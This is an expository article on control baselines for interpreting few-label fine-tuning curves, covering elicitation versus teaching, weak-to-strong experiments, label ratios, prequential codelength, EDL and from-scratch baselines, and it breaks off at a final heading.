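# Control baselines for interpreting few-label learning curves

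## What does a few-label learning curve show?

A few-label learning curve plots a model's performance on a task against the number of labelled examples it has trained on, from none to a few thousand. Researchers use these curves to judge what a model could do before it saw any labels. If a large language model goes from guessing to near mastery after a few dozen examples, they may only have brought out an ability it already had, which is the usual interpretation, or the task may be one that any learner would pick up quickly. Control baselines are comparison runs for telling these cases apart. For example, an experimenter might train the same network from scratch, or train the same model on scrambled labels.

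That earlier training is called pretraining. A neural network's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, start out random. Pretraining adjusts them step by step until the network predicts the next word well across a huge body of text that nobody has labelled for any particular task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples from one task. A labelled example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a film review and the word "positive".

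Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give a typical recipe for the curve. They first tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on each task without fine-tuning. This zero-shot accuracy is the left end of the curve. They then fine-tuned the model in separate runs on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 labelled examples, and tested each resulting model on examples it had not trained on. The random choice of training examples matters most when there are few of them. In three repetitions with different random samples, the median accuracy over 30 tasks ranged from 67% to 73% at 50 labels, but only from about 93% to 94% at 5,000.

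The height of a curve is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, the score expected from blind guessing. Chance accuracy is 50% on a yes/no task with equal numbers of each answer, and about 1.3% on a task with 77 equally common categories.

### The inference from few labels

This section examines the inference that if few labels were enough, the model already had the ability. A latent competence is an ability that a model has from pretraining but does not show until someone prompts or fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning is called elicitation when it brings out a latent competence, and teaching when it creates an ability the model lacked. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when an ability is elicited, a few bits of information in a single example can often be enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

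The inference rests on a sound argument. Thirty-two yes/no labels can form 2³² patterns, about 4.3 billion, so they can single out one rule from at most that many candidates. There are vastly more possible ways to sort film reviews into two groups, so a learner that finds the right one from 32 labels must have strongly favoured it from the start. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which acceptable replies include "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can produce all of these needs one example to determine which kind of reply the task calls for.

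Where the leanings came from is another matter. Networks tend to favour simple rules even when training starts from random weights, so for a simple enough rule the leanings need owe nothing to pretraining. Donoway and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy and label counts do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. Both kinds of fine-tuning improve with more labels, and a latent ability can have the same zero-shot score as an absent one. (Their own proposal, excess description length, measures in bits how much generalizable information a model absorbs in training.)

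Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, also argue that a gain in performance doesn't show whether training elicited a capability or created it. They call it elicitation if the original model could already produce the behavior in practice. For example, if the original model finds a correct solution once in a hundred attempts, training that makes the solution common has elicited it. This criterion is usable, but the answer depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

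### Why weak-to-strong experiments depend on it

The difference between eliciting and teaching matters a great deal in weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model trains on the imperfect labels of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the set-up at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem: people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels instead. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

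$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. On 22 language tasks, recast as yes/no questions with roughly balanced answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

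Burns and colleagues expected students to outperform their supervisors because the labels need only elicit abilities the strong model already has. If so, label errors do limited harm, and flawed human judgement might be enough to direct a very capable system. If the student instead has to learn the ability from the labels, it can average out random mistakes but cannot correct systematic ones. The ceiling is ambiguous in the same way. Burns and colleagues describe it as all of the strong model's knowledge, but the ceiling model was also trained on correct labels, which on an easy task could have taught it the whole skill.

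More recent work ties the effect firmly to pretraining but doesn't settle what pretraining supplies. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on snapshots saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained only a linear output layer on top of each frozen snapshot. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor, while those built on later snapshots succeeded. Success also rose with the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's internal activity. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both scores come from a linear readout of the same frozen network. The experiments also cover only judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The team proves that a student starting from random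 weights must fail, but the proof assumes that the target is too hard to learn from scratch with the labels available, which an experiment would have to measure.

Other results offer support for both elicitation and teaching. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that uses no outside labels and matches or exceeds human supervision on a variety of tasks. This is better evidence for elicitation than any label count, because the model had no outside labels to learn from. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found across 12 pairs of models that students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's. They conclude that part of the gain comes from knowledge the supervisor has and the student lacks, which would be teaching. The finding is a correlation, so it does not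 show which knowledge passed between the models.

### Four explanations for a steep curve

A steep curve can reflect prior knowledge of the task, general benefits of pretraining, an easy task, quick learning of the answer format, or several of these at once.

The inference assumes prior knowledge of the task. On this assumption, the model learned to distinguish praise from complaint during pretraining, and fine-tuning only attaches the words "positive" and "negative" to that distinction.

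Pretraining could also help in a more general way. It may leave a network with serviceable representations of grammar and word meaning, and with weights from which further training goes smoothly, but with nothing that amounts to the task itself. The border with prior knowledge is blurred, as a theoretical model by Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, brings out. Their task comes down to finding one direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pretraining has given the strong network a smaller subspace, of *s* dimensions, that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The network then needs on the order of *s*^(3/2) examples, however large *d* is. Take *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors: that comes to 1,000 examples, where a learner without the subspace needs at least 10,000 or so. Awano and Suzuki call this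 eliciting latent knowledge. One could just as well say that the network learned something new, and learned it fast because pretraining had narrowed the search. (The theory takes the pretrained subspace as given, and the experiments use synthetic data, so whether real language models are in this position is open.)

If the task is easy, pretraining may hardly matter. Suppose the correct label depends on whether a review contains an exclamation mark. Almost any learner will find that rule quickly, so a pretrained model's success with a handful of labels is weak evidence that it had the ability beforehand.

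The answer format can produce a sudden rise too. A model may solve the problem but be marked wrong because it writes a sentence where the scorer expects one word. Je and Raffel scored answers by exact match, and their model got 26% zero-shot on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The task has at most three possible answers, so random guessing would score at least a third. The below-chance score suggests that the model was using the wrong words or matching label names to the wrong classes, and that some of its later rise to 88% came from fixing this. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer, because models tend to learn the format early and quickly.

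### Two identical curves

This example uses invented numbers to show how a pretrained model's learning curve can mislead when there is no baseline to compare it with. In Task A, the model predicts whether a review contains an exclamation mark, which is a surface rule. In Task B, it predicts sentiment, meaning whether the review is favourable. The from-scratch baseline has the same architecture and is trained on the same labels, but it starts from randomly initialised weights.

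| Labels needed for 90% accuracy (invented) | Task A: surface rule | Task B: sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 32 | 32 |
| Same network from random weights | 200 | 8,000 |

Suppose the two pretrained curves also coincide at every other point. Someone who saw only those curves would have to conclude the same thing about both tasks. But pretraining saved 168 labels on task A, where the network learns the rule soon enough without it, and 7,968 on task B. Performance on task B therefore depended mostly on something learned in pretraining, but we can't tell from the table whether that was knowledge of sentiment or a general grasp of English.

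A steep curve may reflect an easy task rather than prior knowledge, a problem called the task-difficulty confound. It would be a minor worry if most tasks needed similar numbers of labels, because a curve much steeper than usual would then stand out.

### How widely label needs vary

Je and Raffel tested 30 tasks drawn from law, medicine, finance, logic puzzles and standard language benchmarks. Some reached human-level accuracy with a few dozen labels, and others took thousands. To compare tasks, Je and Raffel rescale each curve so that 0 is zero-shot accuracy and 1 is human-level accuracy or the best observed score, whichever is higher. The area under the rescaled curve, with label counts on a logarithmic axis, summarizes each task in a single number. An area near 1 means that a few labels were enough to raise accuracy most of the way from the zero-shot level to the upper limit.

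| Task | Zero-shot accuracy | Best after fine-tuning | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 85% | 90% | 0.165 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89% | 95% | 0.235 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 20% | 95% | 0.256 |
| Circa (meaning of indirect answers) | 11% | 91% | 0.671 |
| Temporal sequences (reasoning about the order of events) | 25% | 100% | 0.770 |

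BoolQ and temporal sequences are the two extremes of the 30. Temporal sequences had only 800 training examples, so the study assumes that accuracy would have stayed level up to 5,000. Tracking shuffled objects starts and ends close to temporal sequences, yet its area is a third as large. In general, zero-shot accuracy predicted the area poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.31.

A slow learning curve does not prove that the model lacked an ability before fine-tuning. On SST-2, the model classified 89% of reviews correctly with no fine-tuning, so it clearly had the ability, yet the task ranks among the slowest. The rescaled curve covers only the nine points between 89% and the attainable 98%, and the model gained those points slowly.

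These results don't separate a task's difficulty from the model's prior knowledge, because every learner in the study was pretrained. The study was designed to forecast how many labels a project should pay for. Temporal sequences may have needed few labels because Llama could already reason about schedules, or because the puzzles are regular enough for any network to learn quickly.

### Difficult for which learner?

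The forecasting method shows how much difficulty depends on the learner. Je and Raffel take 32 examples on which the model's predictions are uncertain and compute the direction in which training on each one would push the weights. The more these directions agree, the faster the model tends to learn the task; agreement has a rank correlation of 0.675 with the area under the learning curve. But the formula for forecasting from agreement has to be refitted for each family of models. Fine-tuning a model on 50 examples of a task also lowers the agreement for that same task, from 0.210 to 0.108 on average.

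Calling a task easy therefore requires specifying a reference learner, which is a particular learner without the pretraining in question. The task's difficulty is the number of labels, or bits, that this learner needs to reach a given performance. In the invented example, the reference learner was the same network with random weights. A classifier that only counts words would also learn to detect the exclamation marks from few labels, but it might need far more or far fewer than 8,000 labels for sentiment. Every control baseline requires choosing a reference learner, and what the baseline shows about a task's difficulty holds for that learner.

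## How is the gap between two learning curves measured?

Measuring what pretraining contributed to a task requires two learning curves, one for the pretrained model and one for a baseline trained on the same labels. Experimenters can measure the gap vertically, as the difference in accuracy at a fixed number of labels, or horizontally, as a label ratio, which is the number of labels the baseline needs divided by the number the pretrained model needs to reach the same performance. They can also average the gap over the full range of label counts. Which of two tasks appears to have gained more often depends on the measure used.

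### The same curves, ranked both ways

The accuracies in this table are invented. Both tasks have yes/no answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Accuracy (%) by number of labels | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task C, pretrained | 90 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Task C, random weights | 60 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Task D, pretrained | 55 | 70 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Task D, random weights | 50 | 52 | 58 | 70 | 90 |

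At 32 labels, pretraining adds 30 points of accuracy on task C and 5 on task D. At 512 labels, it adds 1 point on C and 32 on D. The reversal happens because accuracy has a floor at 50% and, in this example, a ceiling at 96%. When both learners are near the same limit, the vertical gap must be small, whatever pretraining did. Both are near the floor on D at 32 labels and near the ceiling on C at 512.

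The label ratio for 90% accuracy is 4 on task C (128 labels against 32) and 16 on task D (8,192 against 512). Floors and ceilings distort this measure less, because it compares the learners at the same accuracy. But we have to choose that accuracy, and the baseline may never reach it. At a threshold of 96%, we know only that the ratio on task D is above 1.

Averaging the gap across columns still requires a choice of weights. With equal weight on all five columns, the average gap is 7.2 points on C and 17.2 on D. If each column gets half the weight of the one before, the average gap is larger on C, at 16.7 points against 13.2 on D. Je and Raffel use a logarithmic axis, which weights the columns roughly equally here because each has four times as many labels as the one before. On a linear axis, the interval from 2,048 to 8,192 labels would make up three quarters of the range.

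Rankings also reverse in real measurements as labels are added. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, trained small classifiers to recognize handwritten digits from three kinds of input: raw pixels, the last layer of a network pretrained on photographs, and the compressed code of a network trained to reconstruct digit images. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct label a higher probability. With 60 labels, the compressed code had the lowest loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for pixels. With 31,936 labels, it had the highest, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for pixels.

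Whitney and colleagues also construct a simple example of why curves cross. Suppose the correct label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of certain bits in a 100-bit string, and the learner isn't told which bits. One classifier gets a hint that matches the correct label 90% of the time, and its accuracy stays at 90% however many examples it sees. Another gets the raw string and stays near chance until it has about 100 examples, after which it can solve for the rule exactly. The hint is therefore the better input until there are enough labels to solve for the rule.

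Their remedy is to fix a loss in advance and count the labels needed to reach it. For a loss of 0.1 on the digits, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels and raw pixels needed 31,936, a label ratio of about 9. The compressed code never reached that loss, so its count is only a lower bound. With 60 labels available, none of the three reaches the target, so the method gives only lower bounds and avoids a premature ranking.

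### From losses to bits

A horizontal or vertical slice uses only one point on each curve, whereas prequential codelength, an idea from data compression, uses every point and has a natural unit, the bit.

Suppose Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same model, and the model gives the correct label a probability *p*, a good code uses −log₂ *p* bits for that label. That is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.15 bits when it is 90%, and 6.6 bits when it is 1%. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) points out that this number of bits is the cross-entropy loss that engineers minimize when they train a classifier.

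But Bob can't train the model himself, because he doesn't have the labels. Alice could send him the trained weights, but that would take far more bits than sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a network with a million weights, at 32 bits each, would take about 200 times as many bits as the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, sent without a model.

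Prequential coding gets around this by having Bob repeat the training:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of the model and agree on every detail of how to train it.
2. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction, and Bob decodes it using the same prediction.
3. Both train their copies on that label, so the copies stay identical.
4. Alice encodes the next label with the updated model, and they continue until Bob has all *n* labels.

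The prequential codelength is the total number of bits sent:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *θ*ᵢ₋₁ is the weights after training on the first *i* − 1 examples. If a model gives four successive yes/no labels probabilities of 50%, 60%, 80% and 95%, the codelength is 1 + 0.74 + 0.32 + 0.07 = 2.13 bits, compared with 4 bits for blind guessing. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier reduced the codelength of 60,000 labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100.

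The model predicts each label before seeing it, so its loss on that label is a held-out loss. The codelength therefore equals, on average, the area under the curve of held-out loss against number of labels. The difference between two models' codelengths measures the gap between their curves. If the codelength for 1,000 labels is 60 bits with a pretrained model and 700 bits with the same network trained from random weights, pretraining saved 640 bits.

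The result can depend heavily on how labels are grouped into blocks and how the first block is encoded. Retraining after every label takes a lot of compute, so experimenters usually retrain after each block instead. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a version that encodes the first block with a uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely, and starts training only after that. This suits few-label questions poorly, because if the first block has 64 labels, a model that masters the task after 10 gets the same codelength for that block as one that has learned nothing.

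A codelength also depends on how the network is trained. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) kept training one network on new images while rehearsing old ones, and adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy. Their codelengths for image datasets were much shorter than earlier published ones. A poorly trained baseline will therefore make pretraining appear to shorten the codelength more than it does.

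### What surplus and excess description length subtract

Some labels stay unpredictable however much a model learns, for example because annotators disagree about lukewarm reviews. Every such label adds to the codelength, so with enough data the total mostly reflects noise in the labels and hardly at all the cost of learning. Surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues introduced, subtracts a fixed tolerance *ε* from the loss at each step:

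$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

*L*(*i*) is the expected held-out loss at step *i* of the training sequence. Once the loss falls to *ε* and stays there, SDL stops growing, so it is the number of bits needed to learn to predict that well. One suggested way to set *ε* is to train a large model on the full dataset in raw form and use its held-out loss. If the labels run out before a learner reaches *ε*, the result is a lower bound on SDL.

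Excess description length (EDL), from Donoway and colleagues, subtracts the test loss that the model itself ends up with:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here *θ*\* denotes the final weights after any number of passes through the data, and *L*_test denotes the average loss per test example. The calculation needs only the training log and a test set, so it doesn't require choosing a tolerance or assuming unlimited data. The result estimates how much information, in bits, the model absorbed from the labels that helps it predict new examples.

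That reading depends on the test set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study a similar measure, prequential regret, which subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels from the codelength. A network that has memorized its training set has almost no training loss, so its regret is nearly the whole codelength, whether or not it learned anything useful. Regret suits their aim of estimating a model's complexity without test data. EDL excludes memorization and is close to zero for random labels.

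EDL can mislead when comparing two learners, though, because it subtracts each learner's own final loss. With 100 yes/no labels, a pretrained model might have a loss of 1 bit on each of the first 10 and no loss after that, so its EDL is 10 bits. A network trained from random weights might learn nothing and stay at 1 bit per label, so its codelength is 100 bits, its final test loss is 1 bit, and its EDL is 0. EDL alone therefore makes the task look easier for the network that failed to learn it. Codelength ranks the two correctly (10 and 100 bits), and so does SDL, because it uses the same *ε* for both learners. Reports of EDL should therefore include each learner's final loss.

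### Claimed signs of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues argue that in elicitation, total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per training example falls steadily as the dataset grows. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example rises before it falls. They report these patterns in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also report that the trainable weights can hold more in teaching than in elicitation. Fine-tuning only a small set of weights starts to lag behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. *Bits That Count* extends the contrast to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

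Several toy models explain where the signs are supposed to come from. In one, called hypothesis collapse, a learner has *m* equally likely candidate rules, and a single example rules out all but one. That example reduces the learner's uncertainty about the rule by log₂ *m* bits, or 3 bits for eight rules. This model represents elicitation, in which pretraining has left the learner with a short list of candidate rules and an example identifies the right one.

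In that model, the paper puts the example's contribution to EDL at the logarithm of the number of possible labels, provided that only one rule fits the example and the rules' predictions are spread evenly over the labels. Both conditions can hold only if there are exactly as many rules as labels. Suppose a yes/no label singles out one rule of eight. The other seven rules predicted the opposite label, so the learner gave the true label a probability of 1/8, and encoding that label took 3 bits. A single yes/no label can carry that much information only if the learner gave it a low probability. On average, under the learner's predicted probabilities, a yes/no label carries at most 1 bit.

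The coverage model is the picture of teaching. A task consists of *K* separate concepts, and the model can handle a concept only after seeing an example of it, which lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. Write *r* for the number of training examples per concept, *n*/*K*. Averaging over random draws then gives

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} \approx \Delta\left(\frac{1 - e^{-r}}{r} - e^{-r}\right)$$

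If the loss on known concepts is zero, the first term inside the brackets is the codelength per example and the second is the final test loss, both in units of Δ. With 100 concepts and Δ = 1 bit, EDL per example is about 0.09 bits at 20 examples, peaks at 0.30 near 179, and falls to 0.10 at 1,000. It starts low because a model trained on only a few concepts still fails most of the test, so subtracting the final test loss cancels nearly all of the codelength. It falls later because new examples mostly repeat concepts already covered in training.

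Format learning complicates this pattern. EDL per example can fall at first as the model learns the answer format, and rise only later, when it starts to acquire the ability itself. An experiment with too few labels would show only the fall, which is supposed to indicate elicitation.

Small totals can also mislead when a rule applies to few inputs. In another toy model, a rule that reduces the loss by Δ bits on a fraction *π* of inputs reduces the average loss by only *π*Δ. A model could learn from scratch to handle a construction that occurs in 1% of reviews, reducing the loss by a full bit on each, and its average loss would drop by only 0.01 bits.

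### Does EDL escape the task-difficulty confound?

Suppose a model's loss is 1 bit per label for the first *k* examples and 0 after that. For any dataset of at least *k* examples, the codelength is *k* bits and the final test loss is 0, so EDL is *k* bits.

A pretrained model that can already judge sentiment might need 10 examples to identify sentiment as what the labels are about, while an untrained network might need 12 to learn a trivial rule. Their EDLs are 10 and 12 bits. Both improve from 1 bit to 0, so EDL relative to improvement doesn't separate them either. With 100 training examples, EDL per example is 0.10 bits for the pretrained model and 0.12 for the untrained network.

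The shape of the curve does not help distinguish the two learners. In this model, EDL per example is zero below *k* examples, jumps to 1 bit at *k*, and then falls as *k*/*n*. If the smallest dataset in the experiment has 16 examples, both learners show a steady fall. By the proposed signs, both would count as elicitation, even though the untrained network had nothing to elicit.

Running the baselines does separate them. Suppose a network from random weights needs 5,000 labels for the sentiment task, while the pretrained model needs 11 for the trivial rule. The label ratios are then 500 for sentiment and about 1 for the trivial rule. EDL measures how much a given learner had to absorb, which depends on both its prior knowledge and the task, and it takes a second measurement to pull those apart. (Experiments that teach a model the skill beforehand and then measure EDL on the same task avoid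 the problem, because the task stays fixed.)

Counting trained parameters instead of labels has the same problem. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning had to build the ability from nothing. But a very simple rule might also fit into a few parameters, so the parameter count also needs to be compared with that of a reference learner.

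Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as a measure of predictive compression, not of knowledge or understanding. A model can have a high EDL because it picked up a superficial regularity, or a low EDL because it already showed mastery of the subject before fine-tuning. EDL also depends on the training algorithm. A learning rate that is too low keeps early losses high and lengthens the code, which could make an ability look taught when the model already had it and was slow to show it. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues present the toy models as illustrations of single effects.

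### Noise among the first few labels

All of these measures are least reliable with few labels, the range that matters most for the argument about elicitation. Part of the noise comes from which examples are drawn, as in Je and Raffel's repeated runs. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) fine-tuned a model on four different sets of 32 labels. On RTE, one of the tasks Je and Raffel also used, the standard deviation of accuracy across the sets was 2.5 points when they averaged over training settings. It was 7 points when they chose the settings by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of the 32 labels and scoring on those.

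The random seed adds more noise, since it determines any random starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Order matters especially for codelength, which counts the model's loss on each label as it arrives. Whitney and colleagues averaged their digit results over eight resampled datasets, each with fresh starting weights. Averaging makes the curve less noisy but can't show how much of the variation came from the seed. A from-scratch baseline probably varies more with the seed than a pretrained model does, because the seed sets all of its starting weights.

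Where a learning curve is flat, a small change in measured accuracy can greatly change the estimated number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. On task C in the table above, the label ratio at 95% accuracy is 4. If the pretrained model had scored 94% instead of 95% at 512 labels, the ratio would have been 1.

A weakness of EDL is that it multiplies the test loss, and any error in it, by the number of training examples. If the loss on individual test examples has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits and the test set has 100 examples, the average loss is uncertain by about 0.02 bits. With 1,000 training examples, that becomes an uncertainty of 20 bits, twice the EDL of the knowledgeable model in the previous example. The test set should therefore be at least about as large as the training set.

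Repeating runs doesn't remove the bias from selection, which shifts the result in one direction. Many few-shot experiments train on a handful of labels but use a much larger held-out set to choose the prompt, the stopping point or other settings. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, where every choice is based on the few labels alone. They tested ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, with 16 combinations of two settings and 32 training labels per task. Across eight language tasks, the combinations that did best on held-out labels averaged 77.2 points and the worst averaged 69.4. Choosing by cross-validation on the 32 labels averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 expected from choosing at random. So about four points of apparent few-shot ability came from held-out labels that weren't counted among the 32.

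Perez and colleagues found the same thing when selecting prompts. They used cross-validation and codelength to choose from up to 16 prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact, with five examples of each kind. Both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve the results.

A label ratio can be misleading if it leaves out the labels used for tuning. Suppose a pretrained model reaches the threshold with 32 training labels and the baseline with 8,000, a ratio of 250. If the experimenter tuned both on the same 500 held-out labels, the totals are 532 and 8,500, and the ratio falls to about 16. Tuning only the pretrained model is worse, because the gap then includes any improvement that tuning would have given the baseline.

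### What to report

Because the conclusion drawn from a single summary number can easily reverse, experimenters should publish both curves in full, starting from zero labels and with chance accuracy marked. The label ratio is the most useful headline number for few-label claims, provided they fix the threshold before seeing the results. A ratio at a second threshold would show whether the first was a lucky choice. If the baseline never reaches the threshold, they should report the ratio as a lower bound.

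Codelength is worth adding when the models output probabilities. It should be reported with the number of labels, the block sizes and the training procedure, and EDL should also be reported with each learner's final test loss. Both learners should train on the same random draws of examples, so that an easy draw helps both, and the plot should show the spread across draws and seeds. Donoway and colleagues also recommend reporting a variance or confidence interval with EDL, particularly for small datasets.

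Perez and colleagues ask researchers to list every setting they tried and how they chose among them, to count validation examples as training data, and ideally to run the final test only once. They also warn against borrowing settings from earlier work that tuned them on the same benchmark, since the labels used for that tuning have already influenced the result. A comparison with a baseline also needs to report how many settings were tried for each learner.

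## What does training from random weights show?

A from-scratch baseline estimates how well a network would do with the same labels but without pretraining. Its starting weights are usually small random numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero. If everything else is the same as in the pretrained run, any difference in performance comes from the starting weights. This comparison measures the overall effect of pretraining but doesn't show which of its effects helped. With only a few labels, the baseline often learns nothing.

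### What to hold fixed

The two networks must have layers of the same kind, number and size. They must also use the same tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads. Developers fit a tokenizer to a large body of text so that common words become single units, which means the baseline retains a little information from that text. Using a different tokenizer for the baseline would be worse, because the two networks would then read different inputs.

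A pretrained language model answers by writing a word, whereas a random network starts out giving similar probabilities to all of the roughly 100,000 tokens it could write. It must use its first labels to learn which tokens are possible answers. Experimenters can remove this difference by scoring both runs using only the probabilities of the permitted answers.

A fair comparison should also tune each network with equal effort, trying the same number of settings for each from a range that suits it. The ranges may differ because a network trained from random weights often needs a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and more passes through the data.

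A version of the baseline that needs less compute freezes the random weights and trains only a small classifier on the network's internal activity. This classifier can use only the information that survives the network's random transformation of the input, whereas a fully trained network can learn whatever features the task needs, so the two baselines measure different things. Frozen random features are the right comparison for a frozen pretrained network, such as the snapshots in Yao and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments. Comparing them with a fully fine-tuned model would mix the effect of pretraining with the effect of training more weights.

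### Information as a difference in program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply the strongest argument for comparing a model with no model at all. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that language models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches them how to present it. To make this precise, the paper defines the complexity of a task *T* at a score *δ*, written *C*(*T*_δ), as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. The conditional complexity *C*(*T*_δ | *θ*) is the same length when the program can use a model's weights *θ* for free. The information that the model has about the task is the difference:

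$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

This definition deals with the task-difficulty confound directly. One line of code can check a review for an exclamation mark, with or without a model, so the information is close to zero even if the model needs very few labels. A program that judges sentiment would be much shorter with a model than without one, so the information is large.

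Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the conditional complexity by writing programs that adapt a model to a task and counting the bits in each script and any data it carries. A program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, or a file of new weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without such a program.

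They applied the same methods to checkpoints with random, pretrained and post-trained weights. (Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.) Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple rules for its answers, its best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. Post-training raised the best scores of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

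Post-training also made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. However, the post-training data included training problems for both tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the reduction.

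The GSM8K result is good evidence that the task is hard for an untrained network of this kind, because the training set had 395,000 problems and the network still solved almost none of the test. The IFEval baseline is harder to interpret because a network can follow some of the rules, such as avoiding commas, without understanding the request. The 26.6% score may therefore reflect very little skill.

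### Why program lengths can't be subtracted

The program lengths measured above are only upper bounds on the information *I*, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general.

The difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference, so it doesn't bound the information in either direction. Suppose the shortest known programs for a task take 1,000,000 bits without the model and 10,000 bits with it, a difference of 990,000. If an undiscovered program of 8,000 bits solves the task without the model, the information is at most 8,000 bits. But the information is 999,500 bits if the million-bit program is the shortest without the model and the shortest with it takes only 500 bits.

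Two bounds do hold, apart from small constants. The information can't be negative, because a program can ignore the model. It also can't exceed the size of the model, because a program could include a copy of the weights. Olmo3-7B has about 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, and ordinary file compression reduces that by a fifth, to about 90 billion bits. So the model's information about GSM8K is between zero and about 90 billion bits, a range too wide to be useful.

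The random-weight runs don't narrow the range of possible values for *C*(*T*_δ). A computer can regenerate random weights from a short seed, so a program that uses a random network needs hardly any extra length to work without being given one. This makes training from scratch a valid way to search for an upper bound on *C*(*T*_δ), but the search found no program that reached the target of 67.6% on GSM8K.

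Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the information *I* directly, and they base their version of the hypothesis on conditional complexity alone. This drops the part of the definition that accounted for easy tasks, so a short program could again mean either that the model contains useful information or that the task is simple. They also suggest using *I* to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. An experiment could prove that *I* is low by finding a short program that does the task without the model, but it could not prove that *I* is high, because that would require ruling out every such program.

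### Effective data transferred

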